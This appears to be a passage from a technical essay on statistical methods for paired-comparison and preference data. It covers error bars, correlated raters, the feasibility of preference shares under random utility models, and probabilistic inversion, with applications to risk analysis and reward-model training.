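Yamasaki's method learns the curve from the data. It first fits the scores using an ordinary curve such as the logistic, then replaces that curve with the one that best matches the observed shares, on the condition that the predicted share never falls as the score gap grows. Alternating these two steps never worsens the fit to the training data, but it may not reach the best solution. In experiments on football, baseball and tennis results, the learned curve could improve both predictions and rankings. It can also leave two items exactly tied when there is too little data to separate them, which a developer might well prefer to a small, unreliable gap. But it can predict a probability of exactly zero, and the log loss becomes infinite if that outcome occurs even once. Because the method still gives each item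 one score, it can't reproduce a group whose majorities form a cycle.

### Error bars by simulation

To put error bars on a fitted scale, Cooke's program simulates new raters:

1. Fit the model to the real answers, using any reference values.
2. Draw a new set of answers at random from the fitted model.
3. Fit the model again to the simulated answers, with the same reference values, and store the scores.
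4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 500 sets of scores, then report the range that contains the central 90%.

Because 60 of the 100 raters picked A, each simulated rater picks A with probability 0.6. About 90% of the simulated groups contain between 52 and 68 picks for A, which gives gaps from ln(52/48) = 0.08 to ln(68/32) = 0.75.

With only two items, a formula gives nearly the same answer. The standard error of the gap is √(1/60 + 1/40) = 0.204, and the conventional 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 0.405.

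| Raters | Picks for A | 95% interval for the gap | The same interval as a preference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.005 to 0.81 | 50.1% to 69.1% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.28 to 0.53 | 56.9% to 63.0% |
| 10,000 | 6,000 | 0.37 to 0.45 | 59.0% to 61.0% |

A developer could use these error bars to see how tightly the data constrain a trained model's behavior. In the first section, training with β = 0.1 on a gap of 0.405 produced a model that writes A about 58 times as often as B. With 100 raters, the interval for this ratio runs from about 1.06 to 3,150, so the data hardly constrain how the trained model should behave. With 1,000 raters, it runs from about 16 to 200.

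But the interval narrows while the split stays at 60 to 40, so it measures estimation uncertainty and not disagreement.

With more than two items, the error bars that matter are those on the differences. Cattelan analyzes the choices of 303 Vienna students who compared six universities. The scale sets Stockholm, the least popular, at zero, so Stockholm has no standard error at all and the standard error for each other university describes its gap from Stockholm. St. Gallen scores 0.325 and Milan 0.240, each with a standard error of about 0.044. Combining these two as if they were independent would give 0.062 for the gap of 0.085, which would then look like chance. The errors are in fact correlated, because both scores are measured from Stockholm. Cattelan uses adjusted figures that allow for this, and the standard error of the gap falls to 0.043, making the difference about two standard errors.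 An analyst who publishes only the usual error bars leaves readers unable to make that comparison. (A neural reward model has no separate parameter for each response, so its intervals require other methods.)

### Answers that are not independent

The simulated raters answer every question independently, which real raters don't. Suppose the 100 answers on A and B came from only ten people, each asked ten times. The program would still report an interval of 0.005 to 0.81. The correct interval depends on why the answers split:

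| Group | Approximate 95% interval with ten raters answering ten times each |
|---|---|
| Leaning | 0.005 to 0.81 |
| Mostly indifferent | −0.23 to 1.04 |
| Divided | −0.86 to 1.67 |

In the leaning group every answer is independent, so ten people answering ten times each are as informative as a hundred people answering once. In the divided group each person gives the same answer all ten times, so the data contain only ten independent opinions. These intervals are rough with so few raters. Reward-model data often come from a small number of annotators who each label many pairs, so intervals calculated without tracking who gave each answer may be much too narrow.

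Answers about different pairs can also be correlated. A student who loves London will tend to choose it over Paris, Milan and Stockholm. Cattelan reviews models that account for this correlation by giving each person their own deviation from the group's score for each item. These models are more realistic, but the calculations become difficult as the number of items grows, and Cattelan explores an approximation that uses the answers two at a time.

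Experts may also make similar errors because they had the same training or read the same accident reports. *Analysis of Correlated Expert Judgments from Extended Pairwise Comparisons* is about this problem. If the errors of n experts have correlation ρ with one another, their average is only as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. At a correlation of 0.3, eight experts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and adding more experts could not raise this above 3.3.

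### Reactor operators

In principle, risk analysts can check their scales against the true values, but in practice they have rarely had the data to do it.

Comer and colleagues came closest in their study of reactor operators. Nineteen certified instructors compared every pair in a set of 15 tasks and every pair in a set of 20, then estimated each task's error probability directly. The researchers scaled the comparisons with Thurstone's model and converted the scores to probabilities using two or four reference tasks, with values taken from the instructors' direct estimates, a standard handbook or simulator experiments. Error probabilities rose roughly exponentially with the scores, as in the example above.

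On a logarithmic scale, the estimates from paired comparisons had a correlation of 0.94 with the direct estimates for the 15 tasks and 0.89 for the 20. Their correlation with the handbook's figures was weaker, at 0.57 in the report's table and 0.40 in its text, compared with 0.68 for the direct estimates. These correlations mostly measure agreement between opinions, since the same instructors supplied both sets of judgments and the handbook's figures are estimates too. Comer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knew the actual error rates, so they couldn't test whether either method predicts them.

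The correlations also can't be used to check the choice of reference tasks, because they would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. Yet that choice had a large effect. With the same two reference tasks, the results tended to fall below the range the instructors considered plausible when the reference values came from the direct estimates, and above it when they came from the handbook. One task had a very low direct estimate and the other had a high handbook value, and each shifted the whole scale in its direction. Using four reference tasks greatly reduced the problem. Error bars from simulated raters would not reflect it, because every refit uses the same reference values.

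### Aircraft wiring

Mazzuchi and colleagues wanted failure rates for wires in 995,328 possible combinations of conditions, such as vibration, temperature and type of insulation. They chose 15 combinations and asked 14 experts which one in each pair would cause a failure sooner. The experts compared all 105 pairs twice, once for broken conductors and once for short circuits. The analysts dropped five experts from the first analysis and three from the second, based on the test for random answering described in the previous section.

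For broken conductors, the lowest relative failure rate was 0.008, for thick aluminum wire, with a 90% interval of 0.001 to 0.018. The highest was 0.265, for copper wire with unsealed splices, with an interval of 0.150 to 0.420. The paper describes the spread as two orders of magnitude, but the highest estimate is 33 times the lowest. A goodness-of-fit test did not reject the Bradley–Terry formula. The analysts then fitted a regression to extend the 15 rates to other conditions. For broken conductors, the regression used ten variables, so 15 data points are too few to test it well.

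All these rates are relative. One of the 15 environments matched the wiring of emergency path lighting, for which airlines have to report failures. Mazzuchi and colleagues planned to use its real failure rate to fix the multiplier, but had not finished the calculation when they wrote the report. Finishing it would not have tested the method, because a single known rate sets the multiplier whatever the experts said. Checking the ratios between environments would take at least a second known rate. The Federal Aviation Administration nevertheless used the workshop's results in developing its risk assessment tool for aircraft wiring.

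### Ships and ferries

Hamilton and colleagues list a 2002 risk assessment of Prince William Sound, an oil tanker route in Alaska, among the uses of the Bradley–Terry model. Several of its analysts then developed a Bayesian method using data from Washington State Ferries. The ferries had only two collisions in 11 years, far too few to show how the risk depends on weather or traffic.

*A Bayesian Paired Comparison Approach for Relative Accident Probability Assessment* (Szwed, van Dorp and colleagues, 2004) uses the answers of eight ferry captains and first mates to 60 questions. For each question, they compared two situations that differed in one respect, such as visibility, and judged how many times more likely a collision was in the worse one, on a scale up to nine. In the model, the probability of an accident is proportional to exp(β₁x₁ + … + β₁₆x₁₆), where the x's describe the situation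 and the β's (unrelated to the penalty weight in the first section) measure how much each factor matters. The logarithm of an expert's answer is the difference between the two situations' sums, plus a random error that follows a bell curve.

A Bayesian analysis starts with a distribution for the unknowns and updates it with each answer. Szwed and colleagues began with β's centered on zero, meaning they expected no factor to matter, and set the random error to the size it would have if someone circled numbers at random. This starting distribution was so wide that, for a question comparing good and bad visibility, it gave a 75% chance that the ratio of the two collision probabilities lay between about 1/50,000 and 50,000.

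According to van Dorp's slides, after all eight experts had answered, there was a 99% chance that bad visibility made a collision between 4.33 and 5.66 times as likely. But the experts' own answers to that question were 5, 5, 3, 9, 7, 9, 3 and 0.5. Only two of them fall inside the interval, and the geometric mean of all eight, 4.0, falls outside it. Taken alone, these eight answers would support a 95% interval of roughly 1.8 to 8.8.

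The interval is so narrow because the model pools all 480 answers and treats every departure from the group's β's as an independent random error. But the expert who answered 0.5 rated poor visibility as safer throughout the questionnaire. This person may have misread the scale or had a reason, perhaps that crews take more care in fog. Either way, at least this expert's departures followed a stable pattern and were not independent random errors.

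*A Bayesian Model for Rare Event Risk Assessment Using Expert Judgment* (Szwed and van Dorp, 2002) reports that the Bayesian results compare favorably with the earlier classical analysis. Since both analyses rely on what the ferry crews believed, their agreement can't show whether the crews were right. The two collisions could help estimate the overall accident rate, but they were too few to test the effect of visibility. The interval of 4.33 to 5.66 is wrong for the expert who disagreed with everyone else about fog, and asking more captains would not have fixed that.

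## Checking whether consistent raters could have produced the data

Thurstone's law and the Bradley–Terry formula both assume a particular curve and give each item one score for the whole group. An analyst can drop these assumptions and assume only that each rater is consistent. In a random utility model, a rater drawn from the group has a utility for every item and, given two items, chooses the one with the higher utility. Utilities may differ between raters in any way. Preference shares are feasible if some population of such raters could have produced them.

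Infeasible shares can look sensible, as Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) show in *Transitivity of Preferences* with an example of two academic advisers choosing where to meet. Jim's adviser chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. Like the group with cyclic majorities in the first section, she is consistent. She always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, and her choices vary because she teaches in three different buildings. Bob's adviser chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. Nobody who always chose the nearest place could produce these shares. Both 90% preferences must hold at once at least 80% of the time, and whenever they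 do, the alumni center must also beat the coffee shop, so its share against the coffee shop would have to be at least 80%.

The same arithmetic applies to a group of raters as to one person on different days.

### Marschak's condition

The economist Jacob Marschak gave the general rule for three items. Number the items 1, 2 and 3, let p₁₂ be the share of raters who prefer item 1 to item 2, and suppose that nobody may declare a tie. The shares are feasible exactly when

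1 ≤ p₁₂ + p₂₃ + p₃₁ ≤ 2.

If every rater is consistent, the shares of raters who agree with "1 beats 2", "2 beats 3" and "3 beats 1" must add up to between 1 and 2. Agreeing with all three statements creates a cycle, as does rejecting all three, so a consistent rater agrees with one or two. The sum of the shares is the average of this number across raters, so it also lies between 1 and 2.

Any shares that satisfy the condition are feasible, which we can show by dealing cards to 100 raters seated around a table (or more raters if the shares are not whole percentages). We deal 100p₁₂ cards that read "1 beats 2", one to a seat, then continue from the next seat with 100p₂₃ cards that read "2 beats 3", followed by 100p₃₁ cards that read "3 beats 1". There are between 100 and 200 cards, so each rater receives one or two, and nobody receives the same card twice. If each rater agrees with the statements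 on their cards and rejects the others, every rater has a consistent ranking, and together they reproduce the three shares.

Jim's adviser passes because her sum is exactly 2, even though her majority choices form a cycle. Bob's adviser has no cycle but fails because the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1.

Neslo extends the condition to raters who may declare ties. If a tie counts for both items, the upper limit rises to 3, because a rater who likes all three items equally agrees that each is at least as good as the next. Three shares can never add up to more than 3, so only the lower limit can still be violated.

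### More than three items

With four or five items, checking Marschak's condition on every set of three is enough. Five items have ten such sets, and each set has two limits, which gives 20 inequalities.

With six or more items, Marschak's condition is no longer enough. Suppose half the raters prefer A to X, half prefer B to Y and half prefer C to Z. Everyone prefers X to B and C, Y to A and C, and Z to A and B. Raters split evenly on all the remaining pairs. Every set of three items passes Marschak's condition, but consistent raters could not have produced these data. A rater who preferred both A to X and B to Y would have a cycle, since everyone prefers X to B and Y to A. The same goes for any two of the three half-and-half preferences, so each rater can hold at most one of them. This is impossible because half the raters hold each preference, which adds up to 150% of the raters.

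The feasible shares form a solid called the linear ordering polytope. For three items, the shares p₁₂, p₂₃ and p₃₁ locate a point in a cube. If everyone has the same ranking, each share is 0 or 1 and the point is a corner. Six of the cube's eight corners correspond to rankings and the other two to cycles. A mixed population lies at the weighted average of its members' corners. Cutting a pyramid off each cyclic corner therefore leaves exactly the feasible points, which fill two thirds of the cube. Each further pair of items adds a dimension, and each inequality corresponds to one flat side of the solid. According to *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a technical companion to the paper about the advisers, the full list has 910 inequalities for six items, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes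 through Network Flows* (2017) reports doubts that anyone will find a manageable list that works for every number of items.

An analyst with one dataset can skip the list and have a computer search directly for a mixture of rankings that reproduces the observed shares. Five items have only 120 possible rankings, and eight have 40,320.

### What Bradley–Terry adds

Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of choosing item 1 over item 2 are V₁/V₂. Multiplying the odds around a circle of three items makes every V cancel, which leaves

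p₁₂p₂₃p₃₁ = p₂₁p₃₂p₁₃.

Hamilton and colleagues trace this requirement to the statistician I. J. Good in 1955 and show that it leads to the Bradley–Terry formula. If the three comparisons are independent, the requirement means that a cycle is as likely in one direction as in the other.

Neslo gives an example that separates the two conditions. If p₁₂ = p₂₃ = 0.75 and p₃₁ = 0.25, the sum is 1.75, so the shares are feasible. Handing out the cards gives one population that fits, with 50 raters who rank the items 1 > 2 > 3, 25 who rank them 3 > 1 > 2 and 25 who rank them 2 > 1 > 3. But the two products differ, at 0.141 and 0.047, so the shares don't fit Bradley–Terry. Under that model, the odds of 3 to 1 for item 1 over item 2 and for item 2 over item 3 multiply to 9 to 1, so 90% of raters should prefer item 1 to item 3, but only 75% do. The simplest version of Thurstone's law predicts 91%.

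So a poor Bradley–Terry fit does not show that anyone is inconsistent. Every rater in this population has a perfect ranking.

### Violations and sampling error

Suppose a different group of 100 raters answers each of the three questions, and 68% of each group choose the item that continues the cycle. The three proportions sum to 2.04, which exceeds the limit of 2 in Marschak's condition. But the sum's standard error is about 0.08, so the excess is about half a standard error and could easily be chance.

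Regenwetter and colleagues test this formally. If the observed shares lie inside the polytope, the model fits perfectly and no test is needed. If they lie outside, they compute the point of the polytope under which the data are most likely. The test statistic, G², is twice the difference between the log-likelihoods of the data under the observed shares and under that point.

The usual chi-squared table gives the wrong p-value here. When the true shares lie on a flat side of the polytope, about half of all samples fall inside the polytope and have a G² of zero, so the correct reference distribution puts half its weight on zero. Near an edge or a corner, the reference distribution is a mixture of several chi-squared distributions, with weights that depend on the polytope's shape at that point.

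The researchers applied the test to a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky, who had concluded that people's preferences can be intransitive. Tversky selected eight of 18 volunteers because they seemed prone to cycles, then had each of them choose 20 times between every pair of five gambles. Six of the eight had shares outside the polytope, but the violation was significant for only one of them. One participant broke six of the 20 inequalities with a p-value of 0.34, and another broke one with a p-value of 0.20. Counting violations is misleading because many small ones can be weaker evidence than a single large one. For example, if ten fair coins are tossed 20 times each, most won't land heads exactly ten times, but a coin that lands heads all 20 times is almost certainly biased.

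Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not selected in this way, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 sets of shares, 18 fell outside the polytope. (The text implies 31, but the table of results shows 18.) Only two violations were significant, both from the same student. Among 107 earlier datasets that pooled answers across people, 12 fell outside the polytope, four of them significantly, which is about as many as chance alone would produce.

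They consider this strong support for consistent preferences, partly because the polytope for five items fills only 5% of the space of possible shares. The test is less strict than that figure suggests. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would have true shares of 50% on every pair, near the middle of the polytope. With 20 answers per pair, this person's observed shares would fall inside it more than 90% of the time. The researchers also report that their test correctly rejected 76.6% of 1,000 alternatives drawn at random from everywhere outside the polytope, but violations close to its surface are much harder to detect.

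Random answers can even hide a real violation. If Bob's adviser tossed a coin half the time, his shares would become 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4, which sum to 1.8 and would pass the test. If half of a group had a cycle in one direction and the other half had the reverse cycle, every pair would split 50–50 and the group would also pass, although nobody in it is consistent. Feasibility means only that consistent raters could have produced the data. If the same people answered all three questions, it is better to look for cycles in each person's answers. The group test is most useful when different people answered different pairs, because then no single person's answers can form a cycle.

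On reward modeling data, both checks need some prompts to have at least three responses, with every pair of those responses compared. The group test also needs several raters to compare each pair.

### Red buses and blue buses

Economists refer to Luce's choice axiom as the independence of irrelevant alternatives, because other options don't affect the odds between two items.

The standard counterexample concerns commuters who split evenly between driving and taking the bus. The bus company then paints half its buses red and half blue. If commuters don't care about color, half of them should still drive. But under the axiom, the odds between the car and a red bus must stay even. The odds between a red bus and a blue one are also even, so each option gets a third, and the predicted share of commuters taking the bus rises from half to two thirds.

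Neslo blames the paradox on confusing indifference with an even split, and works through four scenarios. The estimates of the car's share come from probabilistic inversion, which the next section explains. The last column, which is not in Neslo's thesis, gives every share compatible with the stated preferences.

| Scenario | Prefer car to bus 1 | Prefer car to bus 2 | Between the buses | Neslo's estimate for the car | Possible range |
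|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 55% prefer bus 1, 45% bus 2 | 53% | 40% to 60% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% prefer each | 33% | 0% to 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 60% | 80% | Everyone is indifferent | 80% | None |

The first scenario is feasible but does not fit Bradley–Terry, under which 73% would prefer bus 1 to bus 2. The fourth is impossible. If everyone is indifferent between the buses, anyone who prefers the car to one must prefer it to the other, so the 60% and the 80% would have to be equal. Neslo accepts the scenario because it passes the condition for ties, which checks only that everyone finds bus 1 at least as good as bus 2, though indifference also implies the reverse.

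Neslo's argument depends on scenarios 2 and 3, which both produce an even split on every pair if the survey forces a choice. In scenario 2, commuters distinguish between the buses, so Neslo thinks a second bus line should take riders from the car, as the axiom predicts. In scenario 3 it should not, and an analyst who mistakes scenario 3 for scenario 2 creates the paradox. Neslo adds that the axiom also holds in scenario 3, because the car, like each bus, is among the best options for half the commuters.

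The confusion is real, but the axiom fails even after it is cleared up, because people who like one bus tend to like the other. Suppose half the commuters prefer the car to any bus, the other half prefer any bus to the car, and everyone has a firm favorite color, split evenly within each half. Nobody is indifferent, and every pair splits 50 to 50, as in scenario 2. Yet when the blue bus is added to a choice between the car and the red bus, the car keeps half the commuters and each bus gets a quarter, so the odds between the car and the red bus go from even to two to one. The same happens in scenario 3 when commuters have to board a bus, since being "among the best" does not determine which one they take.

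Economists usually reply with mixed logit, a model in which each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own scores, and the scores vary across the population. Half the commuters might score the car far above both buses, and the other half might score it far below them. The axiom then holds for every individual, but the car gets half of the group's choices and each bus gets a quarter. Neslo objects that analysts who use mixed logit fix the dependence between options in advance instead of inferring it from the data. The objection is fair, but the 33% in scenario 2 also comes from an assumption. The data are consistent with anything from 0% to 50%, and Neslo's method produced a third because it started from independent utilities.

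A reward model trained on pairs has the same weakness when a developer uses it to predict choices among three responses. If two of the responses are paraphrases of each other, the model will tend to overstate how many people would choose one or the other.

### Different populations, identical shares

Suppose half the raters in one group rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in a second group all six rankings are equally common. Every pair splits 50 to 50 in both groups, so Bradley–Terry gives all three responses the same score. But everyone in the first group ranks B second, which makes it an obvious compromise there. In the second group, a third of the raters rank B first and a third rank it last, as with A and C, so B has no advantage over the others.

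Collecting more comparisons of this kind would never separate the two groups. Three items have six possible rankings, whose weights must add up to 1, so there are five unknowns but only three shares. For five items there are 119 unknowns and ten shares. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, conclude that nobody can recover the true population from the shares alone. They look instead for any set of reward functions that matches the shares, which can itself be computationally hard. Some shares at the edge of the polytope do fit only one population. For example, the choices of Jim's adviser fit only a population in which she follows each of three rankings on a third of her days.

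Full rankings would distinguish the two groups. So would asking raters to choose the best of all three items, since B would get no votes in the first group and a third of the votes in the second. For three items, the answers to this question and the pairwise shares together determine the share of raters with each ranking. Raters who prefer B to A either rank B first or rank the items C, B, A, so subtracting the share who choose B as the best of the three from the share who prefer B to A gives the share with the ranking C, B, A. The same method works for the other five rankings.

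With four items, even choices from every possible set are not enough to determine how many people hold each ranking. Suppose everyone prefers both A and B to both C and D. The choices show how many people prefer A to B and how many prefer C to D, but not whether these are the same people. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits the general result to Peter Fishburn in 1998 and reviews later work on the exceptions. In 2022 Turansick worked out exactly which choice data fit only one population. In 2024 Suleymanov showed that an analyst can always single out one population by assuming, in effect, that the preference between A and B is unrelated to the preference between C and D, though that population need not be the real one.

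The third remedy is to link several answers to the same rater. This distinguishes the two groups, because everyone who prefers A to B in the first group also prefers B to C, while only a third of those who prefer A to B in the second group do. Linking also solves the problem with four items, because the analyst can see whether the same people prefer A to B and C to D. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) shows that the joint answers to three two-way choices can identify a single distribution of preferences when the possible preferences are suitably restricted, and the 2026 paper reports a similar result for linked sequences of two-way choices.

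These remedies are simplest when raters never make mistakes. When they do, a mistaken answer can look like a different preference. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) shows that binary comparisons are not enough in general to identify hidden types of rater, but rankings of three responses are.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* works out how much a single forced-choice question leaves undetermined. If 60% of raters choose A, between 0% and 80% of the answers could be guesses by people with no preference. The mostly indifferent group in the first section is therefore the most indifferent group that could produce that split. Repeated questions reveal the lasting disagreement between raters, but only a "no preference" option can distinguish a rater who leans toward A and often errs from one who usually has no preference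 and guesses. The paper proves that raters' answers to both kinds of question, added to the ordinary ones, identify the average preference, the lasting disagreement and the amount of indifference, but it tests this only on simulated data.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when users have different reward functions, a developer cannot learn even which response has the higher average reward without information about who gave each answer. Suppose each rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own scores. If everyone scores A higher by 0.405, 60% of the answers favor A. The same percentage favors A if 61% of raters score A higher by 4 and the rest score B higher by 8, but B then has the higher average score. Knowing who gave each answer would show that the second group is divided, but it would provide little evidence that the minority's gap is 8, since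 a rater with a gap of 5 would also choose B more than 99% of the time.

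## Recovering a distribution of utilities by probabilistic inversion

Feasible preference shares usually fit many different populations of consistent raters, and probabilistic inversion picks one. The analyst simulates many raters, gives each a utility for every item, and reweights them until their choices match the real group's. The result is a distribution of utilities, whereas Bradley–Terry gives one score per item. But much of the extra detail comes from how the analyst simulated the raters rather than from the real raters' choices.

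### From plumes to preferences

In ordinary inversion, we know a function g and an output y, and look for an input x such that g(x) = y. In probabilistic inversion, we know a function G and the distribution of its random output Y, and look for a random input X such that G(X) has the same distribution as Y. For a group of raters, X is the set of utilities of a rater drawn at random, G picks the item with the highest utility, and the distribution of Y is the share of raters who choose each item.

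Risk analysts developed the method for physical models. Kraan and Bedford (2005), in *Probabilistic Inversion of Expert Judgments in the Quantification of Model Uncertainty*, explain that experts can judge only observable quantities, not a model's abstract parameters. Du, Kurowicka and Cooke (2006), in *Techniques for Generic Probabilistic Inversion*, give the example of an airborne plume whose width at distance x is A times x to the power B. Experts have no intuition for A or B, so eight of them judged the plume's width at several distances. The researchers drew 10,000 pairs of A and B from wide ranges and calculated the widths at two of these distances, 500 meters and one kilometer. In 45% of the pairs, both widths were above the values that the experts' combined judgment gave only a 5% chance of exceeding. Reweighting the pairs cut this share to just under 5%. It also made A and B strongly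 negatively correlated, because a high A with a low B gives much the same plume as a low A with a high B.

Cooke published the first version of the PARFUM algorithm in 1994 for problems of this kind, and Du and colleagues developed it into the iterative procedure that analysts use now. In 2007 Cooke and Misiewicz applied probabilistic inversion to choices between energy policies and to wiring failures. Preferences provide less information than the earlier plume data. The experts gave plume widths in meters, which restricted how large A and B could be, but a choice between two responses shows only which has the higher utility.

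### A scale from 0 to 1

Cooke's manual defines the raters' common scale with two reference outcomes. Outcome g is better than every item and has a utility of 1, and outcome b is worse than every item and has a utility of 0. Neslo and Cooke call a group "orientable" if everyone in it prefers g to b. Neither outcome has to be in the survey.

In principle, this gives the numbers a meaning. Under Savage's theory, a rater with a utility of 0.7 for a response finds it as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of g and a 30% chance of b. But paired comparisons don't involve such gambles, so the answers can't show whether the utility is 0.7 or 0.07. Adding g and b to the survey wouldn't help, since everyone would answer those questions the same way.

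The assumption is easiest to satisfy when g and b are extreme. Everyone would rank two drafts of an email below a long, healthy life and above a painful early death. On that scale, though, the two drafts have almost the same utility. Cooke starts by spreading the utilities evenly from 0 to 1, which makes sense only if g and b are not much better or worse than the items. It is then less obvious that all the raters would agree about g and b.

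### Two ways to reweight

Both of the usual algorithms begin with the same steps:

1. Choose a starting distribution. The usual one draws each item's utility independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
2. Draw many sets of utilities from it. Each set is one simulated rater, and all of them start with the same weight.
3. Work out which answer each simulated rater would give to every question.

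Iterative proportional fitting (IPF) then corrects the weights for one question at a time:

4. Take one question. For each possible answer, divide the real group's share by the simulated group's current share, and multiply the weights of the simulated raters who give that answer by the result.
5. Do the same for the next question, starting from the new weights.
6. Keep going through the questions until the shares match on all of them.

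PARFUM, short for "parameter fitting for uncertain models", replaces these last three steps:

4. Correct the weights for each question separately, always starting from the same current weights.
5. Average the corrected weights.
6. Repeat from the averaged weights until they stop changing.

IPF is the much older of the two methods. The engineer J. Kruithof described it in a 1937 paper on telephone traffic, and others later rediscovered it as a way to adjust statistical tables.

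### Ten simulated raters

Neslo and Cooke work through an example with four items, here called A, B, C and D. Raters choose the best of A, B and C, and then the best of B, C and D. The targets for the first set are 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. For the second set they are 25% for B, 50% for C and 25% for D. Ten simulated raters start with a weight of 0.1 each:

| Simulated rater | Utilities of A, B, C, D | Choice from each set | Weight after correcting for the first set | Weight after correcting for the second set | Final weight (IPF) |
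|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.14, 0.82, 0.40 | C, C | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.34, 0.47, 0.89 | C, D | 0.040 | 0.071 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.12, 0.78, 0.81, 0.36 | C, C | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.19, 0.25, 0.05, 0.85 | B, D | 0.100 | 0.179 | 0.195 |
| 5 | 0.86, 0.89, 0.20, 0.25 | B, B | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 0.14, 0.10, 0.31, 0.28 | C, C | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
| 7 | 0.29, 0.21, 0.73, 0.36 | C, C | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.036 |
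| 8 | 0.87, 0.66, 0.43, 0.32 | A, B | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.145 |
| 9 | 0.36, 0.09, 0.13, 0.03 | A, C | 0.250 | 0.305 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 0.31, 0.82, 0.01, 0.60 | B, B | 0.100 | 0.056 | 0.053 |

Only raters 8 and 9 choose A from the first set, so A starts with a 20% share. To raise it to 50%, IPF multiplies their weights by 2.5. B's share already matches its 30% target. C's share has to fall from 50% to 20%, so IPF multiplies the weights of the five raters who choose C by 0.4.

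This fits the first set, but raters who choose B from the second set now have 45% of the weight, and the target is 25%. Correcting the weights to fit the second set exactly lowers A's share of the first to 44%. The errors shrink with each round, and IPF converges after 17. PARFUM takes 75 rounds and ends with weights within 0.0003 of IPF's.

| Item | Mean utility | Standard deviation | Mean with an unlimited number of simulated raters |
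|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.406 | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| B | 0.330 | 0.28 | 0.463 |
| C | 0.251 | 0.24 | 0.512 |
| D | 0.366 | 0.32 | 0.450 |

Neslo and Cooke stress that real applications need far more than ten samples, and the last column, which is not in their paper, shows why. C has the lowest mean with ten simulated raters, although half the group chose it from the second set, but the second-highest with an unlimited number. None of the ten chooses A from the first set and D from the second, though one in six would in a large sample.

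The weights also give correlations between the utilities. For A and B the correlation is 0.53, so a simulated rater who values one highly tends to value the other highly too. The other correlations run from −0.33 for A and D to 0.27 for A and C. (Neslo and Cooke print different figures, including 0.78 for A and B. They note that their correlation matrix is not mathematically valid and blame rounding and the small sample, but the figures do not follow from the utilities and weights they print.)

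### The smallest change that fits

IPF's final weights are not the only ones that hit the targets. Rater 2 could have any weight from 0 to 0.2, as long as the others adjust to match. IPF chooses among these solutions by staying as close as it can to the starting weights. It measures closeness by relative information,

I(q | p) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the starting weight of simulated rater i and qᵢ the new one. The measure is zero if nothing changes and grows as the weights move away from the start. For IPF's solution it is 0.39. Giving rater 2 a weight of 0.15 would raise it to at least 0.60.

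Analysts call the solution with the lowest value "minimally informative" relative to the starting distribution. Imre Csiszár proved in 1975 that if IPF converges, it converges to this solution. Cooke's manual also describes it as the most likely one, because if someone repeatedly drew huge samples from the starting distribution and kept only those that matched the targets, nearly all of them would look like IPF's solution. This is a reason to believe the result only if the starting distribution was a reasonable guess about the raters.

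### When no population fits

Suppose 80% of raters prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. These shares add up to 2.4, above Marschak's limit of 2, so IPF never converges. After many rounds, each correction brings one share to exactly 80% and leaves the other two at about 69% and 51%. The next correction fixes a different share, so the result depends on when the analyst stops. PARFUM brings all three shares to two thirds, the highest level they can all reach at once.

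At each step of PARFUM, every question produces its own corrected set of weights. PARFUM settles on a compromise because it minimizes the sum of the relative information of each set with respect to their average. If the data are feasible, this sum falls to zero, because in the end no question needs a correction. If they aren't, Du and colleagues suggest using the remaining sum as a measure of infeasibility. They proved that PARFUM's steps shrink to zero, but not that the weights converge. Neslo and Cooke credit the proof of convergence to F. Matúš, who had not published it when they wrote.

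According to Du and colleagues, real problems are typically infeasible. In their model of how bacteria spread along a chicken processing line, neither algorithm could match the experts' judgments of six variables, even with 50,000 samples. IPF always fitted the sixth variable perfectly because it corrected that one last. They warn that IPF can also concentrate the weight on very few samples and leave some variables "wildly wrong". They found that PARFUM's fit deteriorated more gently, but had no formal measure of this.

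PARFUM is slower than IPF when the data are feasible. In the manual's example of six policies, IPF matched the shares to four decimal places after 100 rounds, while PARFUM needed 5,000. So it makes sense to try IPF first and switch to PARFUM if IPF does not converge. Having too few simulated raters may also keep IPF from converging, because reweighting cannot create a pattern of answers that none of them gives. Because PARFUM returns an answer for any data, the analyst still needs a test like that of Regenwetter and colleagues to judge whether the misfit could be due to chance.

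### What two items reveal

With only two items, IPF finishes in one step. *Probabilistic Inversion in Priority Setting of Emerging Zoonoses* (Kurowicka, Bucura and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with 10,000 pairs of values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first value is larger in half of the pairs. To make it larger 80% of the time, IPF keeps all the values the same but raises the weight of each of these pairs from 0.0001 to 0.00016 and lowers the weight of each of the others to 0.00004.

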